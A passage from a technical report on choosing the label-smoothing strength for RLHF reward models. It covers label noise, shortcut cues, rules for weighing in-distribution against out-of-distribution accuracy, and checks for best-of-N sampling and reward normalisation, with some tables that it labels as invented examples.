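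Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that the model learns the average label for each kind of input. Random errors then already act like smoothing, so less is needed on top of them. Suppose a share e of the labels is flipped at random and ε* would be best with clean labels. In this report's units, the best value with noisy labels is

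ε = (ε* − e) / (1 − 2e)

If ε* is 0.1, the best value falls to 0.06 with 5% wrong labels, to zero with 10%, and to −0.17 with 20%. A negative value rewards confidence beyond what the labels support. With ε* = 0, the formula gives −e / (1 − 2e), which is the term that Robust DPO adds to the loss for each unit of margin. Wei and colleagues found that the best setting moved from positive to negative as they added wrong labels to several small tabular datasets.

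*Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) tests an intermediate case, in which 20% of the training labels were replaced with random ones and the test labels were kept clean. Smoothing helped. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the network was trained with about 0.2 of the target probability taken away from the recorded label. It then recognised the true class of 53.0% of the mislabelled training images, up from 39.9%, and reproduced the wrong label on 8.3%, down from 17.9%. The gain on ImageNet was smaller, from 70.9% to 71.6% test accuracy, and it disappeared at a smoothing strength of 0.6.

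Lukasik and colleagues argue that smoothing helps because it shrinks the network's weights, much as an explicit weight penalty would, and so makes individual labels harder to memorise. If the same holds for reward models, smoothing should help most where training continues long enough for memorisation. Reward models often train for a single epoch, so there is less memorisation for smoothing to prevent.

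None of the three theories gives a usable setting. Annotator agreement rates suggest that between a sixth and a quarter of recorded preferences are wrong. With that much noise, Chen and colleagues' formula for a clean test would give an ε of about 0.16 to 0.25, and Wei and colleagues' formula would give a negative value unless ε* is large. A developer can test which theory better describes a particular model by flipping another 10% of the training labels at random and repeating a few runs. If the best ε rises, memorisation dominates, but if it falls, the model is averaging over similar pairs and already has more smoothing than it needs.

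### Reward models trained on flipped labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) added noise to four public preference datasets by deliberately flipping labels, then trained reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters. They conclude that accuracy hardly changes until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped, and they report the same pattern on RewardBench.

The figures are less reassuring than this summary. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy on the test set from the same source. A model that peaked at 70% would fall to 66.5% in the best case and to about 55%, not far above guessing, in the worst. Fourteen of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset kept at least 88%, so the worst cases are unusual. Still, even the smallest loss is larger than the differences of one or two points that a sweep over ε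 is meant to detect.

Flipping 30% of labels at random, as in this experiment, changes the average loss in the same way as smoothing with ε = 0.3. Flipping also adds random variation that smoothing avoids, so smoothing at 0.3 should reduce accuracy less than flipping did. Shen and colleagues found that added noise mostly moved the predicted probabilities towards one half and seldom changed which response the model preferred, as expected from the algebra for smoothing. Models trained with ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 would then differ far more in confidence than in accuracy, on both ID and OOD pairs.

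More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, although it is based on a different measure. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and trained much smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its choices. In some runs they drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They then used the small models for best-of-N sampling and scored the chosen responses with the large one. The best score still grew with the amount of data at close to the predicted rate, though the formula fit slightly less well. For the smallest model, it explained 95% of the variation with noisy labels and 99% without noise. Labels drawn this way are wrong mostly on near-ties, where a mistake matters little, so the result is weaker evidence about careless or biased annotators.

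### A shortcut that smoothing does not remove

OOD accuracy might also improve because smoothing makes a model rely less on shortcuts, such as preferring the longer response. A shortcut works on the training source and fails elsewhere, so relying on it less would lower ID accuracy and raise OOD accuracy, which would explain why the two disagree. A small example shows that smoothing need not have this effect when data is plentiful.

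Suppose a reward model uses only two cues. A reliable cue, such as whether a response answers the question, favours the preferred response on 75% of both training and out-of-distribution pairs. A shortcut, such as length, favours it on 80% of training pairs but only 50% of out-of-distribution pairs. The two cues' errors are independent. The model gives each cue a weight, which it adds to the margin if the cue favours the preferred response and subtracts otherwise.

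With unlimited data and no smoothing, the weights are ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 for the sound cue and ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 for the shortcut. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 changes each fitted probability from p to (1 − 2ε)p + ε. When the cues agree, the response they both favour wins 92.3% of the time in training, so the fitted probability is 83.8%, a margin of 1.65. When they conflict, the response favoured by the shortcut wins 57.1% of the time, so the fitted probability is 55.7%, a margin of 0.23. The two weights must add up to 1.65 and differ by 0.23, so they are 0.71 for the sound cue and 0.94 for the shortcut.

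| | No smoothing | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the sound cue | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| Weight of the shortcut | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| ID accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| OOD accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| ID cross-entropy | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| OOD cross-entropy | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Smoothing makes both weights smaller, but the shortcut's is still larger than the sound cue's, and the ratio between them rises slightly, from 1.26 to 1.32. The shortcut therefore still determines the prediction whenever the two cues disagree, so the smoothed and unsmoothed models are equally accurate on each test. A model that used only the sound cue would score 75% on both tests.

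Smoothing makes the in-distribution cross-entropy slightly worse, but it improves the out-of-distribution cross-entropy from worse than the 0.69 that guessing gives to slightly better. A developer who chose ε by held-out loss would therefore find two different best values here, although ε doesn't affect which response the model prefers.

With more cues, smoothing can make a shortcut stronger relative to the sound cues. Suppose there are two sound cues, each right on 75% of pairs, and a shortcut that is right on 88% of training pairs. Without smoothing, the sound cues have a combined weight of 2.20 and outweigh the shortcut, which has a weight of 1.99. With ε = 0.1, the best weights are 0.54 for each sound cue and 1.17 for the shortcut, which now outweighs the two combined. ID accuracy falls from 89% to 88%, and OOD accuracy falls from 75% to 50%. As in the earlier example of three ranked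 responses, this happens because no set of weights that add up can fit every combination of cues after smoothing. A network flexible enough to fit each combination separately would avoid the problem.

### Shortcuts in limited training

Any benefit against shortcuts must therefore come from limited data or from the course of training, and there is good evidence for such a benefit outside reward models. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built an artificial task in which one input always gives the right answer. A second input, the shortcut, is ten times as large and agrees with the answer on 90% of training examples. The other 298 inputs are noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples with the ordinary loss classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the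 shortcut agreed with the answer only 10% of the time.

The ordinary loss favours this outcome because it keeps falling as margins widen. The shortcut is large, so a small weight on it widens the margin on most examples. The model then memorises the remaining tenth using the noise. Puli and colleagues prove that a linear model with fewer inputs than examples can give every training example the same margin only by relying on the perfect input alone. They therefore tried four losses that fall until the margin reaches a set value and rise beyond it.

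All four helped on real data. The lowest accuracy for any group rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, and from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9% on detecting toxic comments. These are averages over only two seeds, but the gains also appeared on a third dataset and when the developers chose settings without group labels.

The smoothed loss has the same shape, so it might have a similar effect. But Puli and colleagues did not test it, and their theory requires a cue that is always right. Preference data has no such cue, since annotators disagree about many pairs. It is reasonable to conjecture that the result applies to reward models, but the two-cue example is a reason not to rely on it.

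To check for this effect, a developer can split the OOD pairs by whether a suspected shortcut favours the better response. For length, this means separating pairs in which the longer response is better from those in which the shorter one is. If a larger ε weakens the shortcut, accuracy should rise on pairs where the shorter response is better and fall or stay level on the others. A rise in both groups suggests another cause. The developer can also compare saved checkpoints, since an advantage that appears only late in training suggests that smoothing is preventing memorisation.

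### Changes inside the network

Smoothing also changes a network's internal representations, and research on images suggests that this hurts performance on new tasks. Müller and colleagues plotted the activity in the second-to-last layer of several image classifiers. Without smoothing, the images of each class formed a broad cluster, and an image's position showed how much it resembled other classes. Smoothing tightened the clusters and removed much of this information.

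The loss of information mattered when the classifier served as a teacher for a smaller one. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with smoothing had an error of 0.59%, compared with 0.67% for a teacher trained with another way of limiting overfitting, but its student's error was higher, at 0.91% compared with 0.74%. A reward model has only two possible answers, so it has no resemblances to other classes to lose, but it could lose the difference between a slightly better response and a much better one, because smoothing pulls the margins of all easy pairs towards the same value. This would matter to a developer who trains a smaller reward model on the margins of a larger one.

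In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses, then froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on their representations for eight other image collections. Label smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.6% but lowered accuracy on seven of the eight other collections. The largest fall was on car models, from 60.3% to 54.8%. If reward models behaved the same way, more smoothing would raise accuracy on ID pairs and lower it on OOD pairs, the reverse of the GRAM pattern.

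A penalty on the square of the network's outputs was one of the four losses that helped Puli and colleagues' models in unfamiliar groups, but in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of penalty cut accuracy on car models to 48.3%. Limiting margins can evidently help when the task stays the same and a shortcut fails, but hurt when frozen representations are used for a new task. An OOD test for a reward model is usually closer to the first situation, since the model keeps its scoring layer and still judges which response is better.

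The harm also disappeared when Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network on each new collection. Average accuracy was 86.2% without smoothing and 86.3% with it. The losses had mainly changed the last third of the network, which retraining could adjust. This result is consistent with the music reward model, where smoothing in the first stage did no harm after fine-tuning on human choices.

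For reward models, Le and colleagues provide the closest evidence that representations affect OOD accuracy. They added a penalty that keeps a model's internal activity close to that of the original language model, on the theory that training on one source distorts generally useful representations. In one case, the penalty raised the student's lead over its teacher on unfamiliar pairs from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons of ID and OOD performance. These results support the idea that drift from the original representations hurts OOD accuracy, but they aren't evidence that smoothing increases the drift. Smoothing could just as well reduce it, because narrower margins may require smaller changes to the network.

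Measuring the drift at each ε requires only the saved checkpoints and a copy of the original language model. A more direct test is to freeze the reward models trained with the two candidate values, fit a new scoring layer to each on a few thousand OOD pairs, and compare them on held-out OOD pairs. If the model with less smoothing is now clearly better, smoothing has removed information needed to judge OOD pairs. If the two models are equally good, their representations contain similar information, and the original gap in OOD accuracy came from how the original scoring layers used it.

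## Choosing a value when the curves disagree

If a sweep confirms that one value of ε gives higher accuracy on ID pairs and another on OOD pairs, the choice between them depends on which pairs the reward model will judge in use. Each test accuracy is a good estimate of accuracy in use only if the test pairs resemble the pairs the model will judge.

### Which pairs the model will judge

If a developer wants to filter more data from the source that supplied the training pairs, the reward model will judge ID pairs, so ID accuracy should determine the smoothing strength. In best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, the reward model instead scores responses from the developer's own language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning uses the reward model only to score the current language model's responses to the reinforcement learning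 prompts. Accuracy on a benchmark with very different prompts or responses may therefore be misleading.

If the training responses came from language models other than the one the reward model will score, the pairs it scores in use are OOD even when the prompts are familiar. Hong and colleagues call this condition response-disjoint. The developer then needs an OOD set with responses from the language model that the reward model will score.

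The best reward model for best-of-N sampling can also differ from the best one for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues tested some reward models that did not match the language model they were meant to train, or that had been trained on OOD prompts. These did well on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-N sampling but lagged behind in PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Among four reward models with neither problem, benchmark scores ranged from 60.0 to 68.7, but results after PPO ranged only from 59.5 to 60.4. A gain of a point or two in OOD accuracy may therefore make no difference after PPO.

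The most direct solution is to label some pairs from the intended use. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) makes the same point about image classifiers, noting that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect a small labelled set of them. By the earlier formula, detecting a two-point gap between two models takes about 2,000 pairs if the models rank 10% of them differently, and people need to label only the 200 or so pairs on which the models disagree. Developers who can't do this, perhaps because they are releasing the model for others to use, need a rule for combining the ID and OOD results.

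### Six rules applied to one sweep

The accuracies in this table are invented. A shortfall is the distance in points from the best score in the same column.

| ε | ID | OOD | Equal-weight average | ID shortfall | OOD shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.0% | 80.5% | 75.75% | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 72.0% | 81.8% | 76.90% | 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 71.6% | 83.9% | 77.75% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 70.6% | 84.6% | 77.60% | 1.4 | 0 |
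| 0.2 | 68.8% | 83.8% | 76.30% | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Six common rules give these results:

| Rule | Assumption | Chosen ε |
|---|---|---|
| Best ID accuracy | Pairs in use resemble the training source | 0.01 |
| Best OOD accuracy | Pairs in use resemble the OOD test | 0.1 |
| Best weighted average | The developer knows the mix (here, half and half) | 0.05 |
| Best OOD accuracy with ID at most one point below its best | OOD pairs matter more, but ID accuracy has a minimum | 0.05 |
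| Smallest worst-case loss | The mix is unknown | 0.05 |
| Simplest value within one standard error of the best | Small gaps are noise | 0.01 on ID, 0.05 on OOD |

The best-ID rule fails when a model gains accuracy by learning its annotators' habits, because the ID test labels reflect those habits too. The best-OOD rule fails when the OOD test is unlike the intended use. It also allows any loss of ID accuracy, however large.

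The weighted average has a simple interpretation. If a share w of the pairs in use are like the OOD test and the rest are like the ID test, then

accuracy in use = (1 − w) × ID accuracy + w × OOD accuracy

so w should be an estimate of that share. In the example, moving from 0.01 to 0.05 loses 0.4 points on ID pairs and gains 2.1 on OOD pairs. The two values tie when 0.4(1 − w) = 2.1w, which gives w = 0.16. Moving on to 0.1 loses another 1.0 and gains 0.7, for a tie at about w = 0.59. So 0.01 is best below 0.16, 0.1 is best above 0.59, and 0.05 is best in between.

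Wrong labels distort this calculation. If a quarter of the ID labels are wrong at random and the OOD labels are all correct, each ID gap in the table is half the true gap. Doubling the ID gaps moves the two ties to w = 0.28 and w = 0.74, so a developer who ignores label noise tends to choose too large an ε. Consistent labeling mistakes can have the opposite effect, because part of the ID advantage may then be worthless.

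An ID floor is easy to explain to colleagues, but small measurement errors can change its result abruptly. Suppose ε = 0.01 had scored 72.7% on ID pairs instead of 72.0%. The floor would rise to 71.7%, which excludes 0.05, and the rule would select 0.01. If 0.01 had scored 71.6%, the floor would fall to 70.6% and the rule would select 0.1. Varying this one score within a 1.1-point range can therefore change the selection to any of the three values.

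To minimize the worst-case loss, the developer takes the larger of the two shortfalls for each ε and chooses the ε where it is smallest. The larger shortfall is 0.7 points for ε = 0.05, 1.4 for 0.1 and 2.8 for 0.01. Each figure also limits the accuracy lost through a wrong guess about w. Whatever the mix of the two kinds of pair, a model with ε = 0.05 is at most 0.7 points less accurate than the best model for that mix.

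The rule has to use shortfalls rather than raw accuracies because ID accuracy is lower than OOD accuracy in every row. Maximising the lower raw score would therefore ignore the OOD results and choose 0.01. Small test sets can also make the choice unreliable. On a set the size of HHH-Alignment, two or three answers could shift accuracy by more than the 0.7 points that decide this example.

The one-standard-error rule treats all values within one standard error of the best as tied and picks the simplest. Suppose the gap between two models has a standard error of 0.9 points on both tests. Then 0.01 and 0.05 tie on ID pairs, while 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 tie on OOD pairs. In the table, "simplest" means closest to ordinary training. Statisticians usually prefer the most strongly regularised model, which would mean choosing 0.05 on ID pairs and 0.2 on OOD pairs. Either way, the rule doesn't combine the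 two tests, although here 0.05 is the only value in both tied groups. With small test sets, the standard error is so large that the rule picks the simplest value almost regardless of the results.

A developer who can estimate w should use the weighted average. Otherwise, choosing the value with the smallest worst-case loss is a reasonable default, because it doesn't require guessing the mix and doesn't have the floor's sharp cut-off.

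### Whether ID and OOD accuracy rise together

The best-ID rule would be enough if the models with the best ID accuracy were usually also best on OOD pairs. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found such a relationship among more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. They rescaled both accuracies and fitted a straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a later re-creation of the test set for models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing the regularisation, the training time or the amount of data moved models along the line but not away from it. Label smoothing is a form of regularisation, so these results suggest that it should usually raise or lower ID and OOD accuracy together.

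*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) found some similar evidence for reward models. It compared three kinds, including the standard kind and the kind implied by DPO, and those that better predicted held-out ID preferences also did better in best-of-N sampling with a large N. But with only three kinds, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy on images from a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks on the same dataset for one to ten epochs. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The pattern was clearer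 when they also trained classifiers to rely on different features from one another. They found inverse patterns, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed such patterns because of the models they compared. The inverse relationship disappeared from Teney and colleagues' own data when they kept only the versions trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together. Researchers who keep only the models with the best ID accuracy can't find it either. In a sweep over ε, the equivalent mistake is to compare only final checkpoints, or to mix runs with different seeds in one plot.

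The two sets of results are compatible. Miller and colleagues tested models ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, with widely varying accuracies. A line can fit such a wide range almost perfectly even if it can't predict the order of two models a point apart, and the models in a sweep over ε often differ by only a point or two. The relationship between the two accuracies can also change direction within one sweep. In the invented table, both accuracies rise from ε = 0 to 0.01, they move in opposite directions from 0.01 to 0.1, and both fall from 0.1 to 0.2.

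Memorised label errors are one possible reason OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 classifiers on satellite images whose region was a misleading clue to the label. In one version of the data, they added random errors to half of the labels. Among models that fitted every noisy label, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Among models trained with early stopping or stronger regularisation, the two still rose together, though less closely than with clean labels. In a simpler artificial task with some wrong labels, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy.

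Preference data has noisy labels and misleading clues such as length, so reward models could show the same reversal. But many reward models train for a single epoch and never fit all their labels. A developer can check this by measuring accuracy on the training pairs. If training accuracy is close to 100% at small ε and clearly lower at large ε, memorisation is a plausible reason for the disagreement. If it is far below 100% at every ε, the results of Sanyal and colleagues suggest that ID and OOD accuracy should still mostly agree, so it is worth checking again whether an apparent disagreement is noise.

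### Selecting on an OOD benchmark

Since ID accuracy isn't always a safe guide, a developer may prefer to choose ε on an OOD benchmark. The benchmark then becomes a selection set, and the winning score is no longer a fair estimate of OOD accuracy, even though no benchmark pair appeared in training. That score is partly luck, and the choice of ε used information about the benchmark that wouldn't be available for unfamiliar pairs.

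Research on domain generalisation, the problem of training on some data sources and performing well on another, shows how much this can matter. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three selection procedures, each of which depends on an assumption about the test data:

- Training-domain validation chooses the model with the best accuracy on held-out examples from all the training sources together. It assumes that the test source is similar to them, and it corresponds to the best-ID rule.
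- Leave-one-domain-out validation repeatedly trains on all sources but one and tests on the missing one. It assumes that the training and test sources are draws from the same wider population of sources.
- Test-domain validation chooses the model with the best accuracy on examples from the test source itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to benchmark methods, because it requires access to the test source.

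They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets. The table shows OOD accuracy for ordinary training under each procedure. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the link between colour and label changes from one source to another.

| Selection procedure | All seven | Colored MNIST | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 52.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 34.2% | 68.7% |
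| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.7% |

Selecting by ID accuracy did better than leaving one domain out, but most of the difference came from Colored MNIST, which has only two training sources, so holding one out leaves just one to train on. On the other six collections, the difference was 0.8 points, and access to the test source added 1.2 points. The latter figure roughly indicates how much a developer could gain by labelling pairs from the intended use.

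Test-domain validation can also change which method appears to be best. On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training by 11.7 points (70.2% against 58.5%) when both used the test source for selection. With training-domain validation, it was 0.2 points behind. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) advises against tuning on the test source, partly because such gains disappear without it, and reserves a separate source for validation.

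*OoD-Bench* (2021) likewise selects on data that resembles neither the training source nor the test source. The earlier advice to choose ε on one OOD benchmark and report accuracy on another follows the same principle. If a developer has to use one source for both, making fewer comparisons reduces how much the selection inflates the reported accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method 20 evaluations on the test source and used only the final checkpoint. Testing seven values of ε with ten checkpoints each would require 70 evaluations.

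Results on one OOD benchmark may also be a poor guide to results on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets throughout training. They removed the part of each OOD score that ID accuracy could predict and correlated the remainders between test sets. For the same two test sets, the correlation could be positive with one model and negative with another. The models were trained on at most 128 examples, far fewer than a reward model normally gets, but the effects of smoothing in Yang and colleagues' experiments also differed between OOD sets. A developer should apply the selection rule to several OOD sets to see whether the choice of ε changes.

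### The rule behind GRAM's choice

Wang and colleagues chose ε = 0.1, which they called a balance. It also had the highest RewardBench accuracy, so the best-OOD rule would have selected the same value. A rule requiring ID accuracy to be within one point of the best would have excluded it. An equal-weight average of ID and RewardBench accuracy would have been higher at 0.1 than at 0.01 only if RewardBench accuracy was more than 1.5 points higher at 0.1.

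The choice still suits GRAM's purpose. It was meant to be a general reward model that other developers could apply to new tasks, so OOD accuracy deserved a large weight. HHH-Alignment, which the paper doesn't report using to choose ε, also provides a partial check on whether selection inflated the results. GRAM scored 85.4% there and the ordinary generative model 80.3%. This 5.1-point gain is the same as on RewardBench, so GRAM's overall advantage seems to extend beyond the benchmark that determined ε. The paper doesn't report HHH-Alignment results for other values of ε, so it is unclear whether 0.1 is better than 0.01 there.

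### Leaving one preference source out at a time

A developer whose training data come from several sources can test OOD accuracy on those sources and save the benchmark for final evaluation. With four sources, for example, the developer trains four models for each value of ε, leaving out a different source each time, and tests each model on the omitted source. The average of the four accuracies is the score for that ε. After choosing a value, the developer trains a final model on all four sources.

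The following results are also invented:

| Source left out | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers' chats | 64.0% | 64.8% | 64.5% |
| Summaries | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.1% |
| AI-labelled pairs | 74.5% | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| Votes from a public website | 63.8% | 64.1% | 63.5% |
| Average | 67.1% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| Average without AI-labelled pairs | 64.7% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

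The overall average is best at 0.1, but only because of the AI-labelled source. If people's preferences matter most in use, 0.05 is the better choice. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) warns that results depend heavily on which source is left out, so the developer should check each row before using the average.

Sources that share prompts or annotators should be left out together, or the missing source won't be new to the model. Leaving out sources also reduces the training data, which could change the best ε. To check this, the developer can train comparison models on a random three quarters of the pairs from all four sources. If the ε with the best ID accuracy is also larger for these models than in the full sweep, the smaller training set may explain the increase.

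The main obstacle is the number of runs. Five values of ε, four sources and four seeds take 80 runs, compared with 20 for an ordinary sweep. Testing only the three leading values reduces this to 48. Even then, each run only tests a change from some existing sources to another, and these sources might all differ from the responses that a new language model will write.

The best recent evidence suggests that the extra runs often aren't worthwhile. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, compared rules for choosing among 64 combinations of six image-classifier settings, including label smoothing. One rule kept the 16 combinations with the best ID accuracy, then chose among them by average accuracy on left-out sources minus a penalty for variation between sources. Zaveri designed the rule on two collections of images and fixed it before testing it on two others.

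OOD accuracy was 0.1 points higher on average with the rule than with choosing the value that had the best ID accuracy (95% confidence interval −0.7 to +1.0). The rule did better on five test sources and worse on nine. These results don't establish that the two methods are equally good, but they give no reason to use the one that takes more resources. In an earlier experiment on product reviews, a rule that gave extra weight to the worst left-out source led to a loss of 0.3 points.

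Zaveri also tried versions with an ID floor. A floor that allowed a loss of up to half a point of ID accuracy lowered OOD accuracy by 0.5 points on average, and one that allowed a full point barely changed it. Both intervals included zero. These rules used accuracy on left-out sources to choose among the eligible combinations, so they don't test a floor combined with labelled pairs from the intended use. Label smoothing varied along with five other settings, so the results don't show how the rules would perform when only ε changes.

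Choosing the rule by its results was no more reliable. When Zaveri picked the rule that did best on three collections and applied it to the fourth, OOD accuracy was on average 0.4 points lower than with the best-ID rule. A developer should therefore settle on a rule, including any weight or floor, before seeing the sweep. Trying several rules and keeping the one with the best result is another round of selection, and the developer can only tell whether it helped by testing on pairs not used in any selection.

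## Checking the chosen value in use

Every rule for choosing ε in the previous section uses pairwise accuracy, which ignores the size of the margin. Smoothing mainly affects that size, so two values of ε with nearly equal accuracy can still give different results in use. A developer can check for this by testing the two or three leading values on the reward model's intended task. The right test depends on whether the model will be used for best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning.

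### Picking the best of several responses

In best-of-N sampling, only the order of the scores matters. Halving every score leaves the chosen response the same, so reward models trained with different ε can be compared without rescaling their scores.

Pairwise accuracy is still an imperfect guide, because it weights every pair equally while best-of-N sampling uses only the top-ranked response. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. A reward model that ranks the worst response first and the other 15 in the correct order gets 105 pairs right (87.5%), but best-of-16 sampling then returns the worst response. A model that ranks the best six correctly and reverses the order of the other ten gets only 75 pairs right (62.5%), but sampling returns the best response.

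Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses per prompt on seven tests, including mathematics, code and factual questions. The results correlated at 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores, which leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. The 113 models also differed from one another far more than models trained with neighbouring smoothing values do, so a one-point gain on the benchmark may not lead to better choices among responses.

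Testing the candidate reward models directly takes little work. The developer's language model writes 16 responses to each of several hundred prompts, and each reward model picks one response per prompt. People or a stronger model then compare the picks only where they differ. For generative reward models, Wang and colleagues find the best response by comparing the best so far with each new response in turn. A generative model's preferences can be circular, so the winner may depend on the order, and every candidate should therefore receive the responses in the same order.

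### How score size affects reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

objective = average reward − λ × KL

The KL divergence measures how far the language model's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant c gives

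c × average reward − λ × KL = c × (average reward − (λ / c) × KL)

The factor outside the brackets doesn't change which language model scores highest, so multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect as dividing the penalty by c.

Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the optimal margin from 4.60 to 2.20. If λ stays the same, the effective penalty roughly doubles for the pairs on which the reward model is most confident. In theory, the optimal language model multiplies the starting odds of one response over another by e^(gap / λ), where the gap is the difference between their scores. With λ = 2, a gap of 4.60 raises the odds tenfold, while a gap of 2.20 raises them only threefold. The reward model with ε = 0.1 could then look safer or less effective only because the language model changed less.

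Changing λ can't fully correct for this, because smoothing shrinks large margins more than small ones. For a model that fits its smoothed targets exactly, the margins are:

| Share of annotators who agree | Margin at ε = 0.01 | Margin at ε = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.23 |
| 75% | 1.07 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| 95% | 2.77 | 1.82 | 1.53 |
| 100% | 4.60 | 2.20 | 2.09 |

Even after rescaling, the model with ε = 0.1 gives relatively more weight to close calls and less to clear ones. This is a real effect of smoothing, so the comparison should keep it and remove only the difference in overall scale.

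### Putting rewards on the same scale

The experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* normalized the rewards from each reward model. The starting language model wrote ten responses to each of 500 prompts from the reinforcement learning set, and each reward model scored all 5,000 responses. During training, the experiments subtracted the reward model's mean score from each reward and divided the result by the standard deviation of its scores. A developer comparing values of ε should normalize with the same 5,000 responses for every value, then start from the same λ.

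Wang and colleagues instead normalized GRAM's rewards using the mean and variance of the latest 1,000 scores. This keeps the rewards in a steady range, but the scale changes as the language model changes, possibly at a different rate for each ε. Fixed constants make the comparison between ε values easier to interpret.

Differences in average score between prompts also inflate a standard deviation taken over all responses. Training on preference pairs doesn't determine these differences, because it only compares responses to the same prompt, and they don't help reinforcement learning choose between responses. Dividing by the square root of the average variance within prompts avoids this problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports broadly similar results with that version.

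No single constant suits every prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) took a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data and plotted the scores of 100 responses to each of ten prompts against their ranks. The relationship between score and rank varied considerably across prompts. This is a reason to try two or three values of λ for each ε, and to compare language models that have moved the same KL distance from their starting point.

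### Scores with too little spread

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a language model slowly. If the language model's responses to a prompt all receive nearly the same score, making one more likely than another gains little reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this with the reward variance, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. It proves a lower limit on the training time needed for a given improvement, which scales as the variance to the power −1/3. Dividing every margin by 2.1 would cut the variance by a factor of 4.4 and raise that limit by a factor of about 1.6. Normalising the rewards removes a slowdown caused by such rescaling, so the theorem is not a reason to avoid a larger ε once the scales match.

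How the spread in reward is distributed across prompts can still matter. One experiment used the reward model ArmoRM to stand in for people's true preferences. The experimenters made a second version by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which left every ranking intact and so kept the model perfectly accurate. After normalisation, this version had a reward variance of 0.111. A trained reward model had a variance of 0.630 but ranked only 66.0% of the language model's own response pairs correctly. True reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate version than with the trained model. In the first few passes over the data, some imperfect models even raised true reward more than ArmoRM's unaltered scores did, but on long runs their true reward levelled off sooner and could decline.

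Across the reward models in that experiment, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy on the language model's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, partly because the comparison included the deliberately slow model. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Higher variance isn't always better. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

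Accuracy on other models' responses was a poor substitute for accuracy on the language model's own. A reward model trained only on responses from a public dataset ranked 76.2% of that dataset's pairs correctly but 58.7% of the language model's. One trained entirely on the language model's responses ranked 63.0% of the dataset's pairs correctly and 66.0% of the language model's. Reward models of the first kind worked poorly for training the language model, so the value of ε that scores best on an OOD benchmark may not be the best for the language model's own responses.

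The 5,000 scores from the normalisation step are enough to check the spread. For each ε, the developer computes the variance of the scores for each prompt and counts the prompts with variance close to zero. The count applies to only one language model, since the best teacher changed with the language model in the experiments with public reward models.

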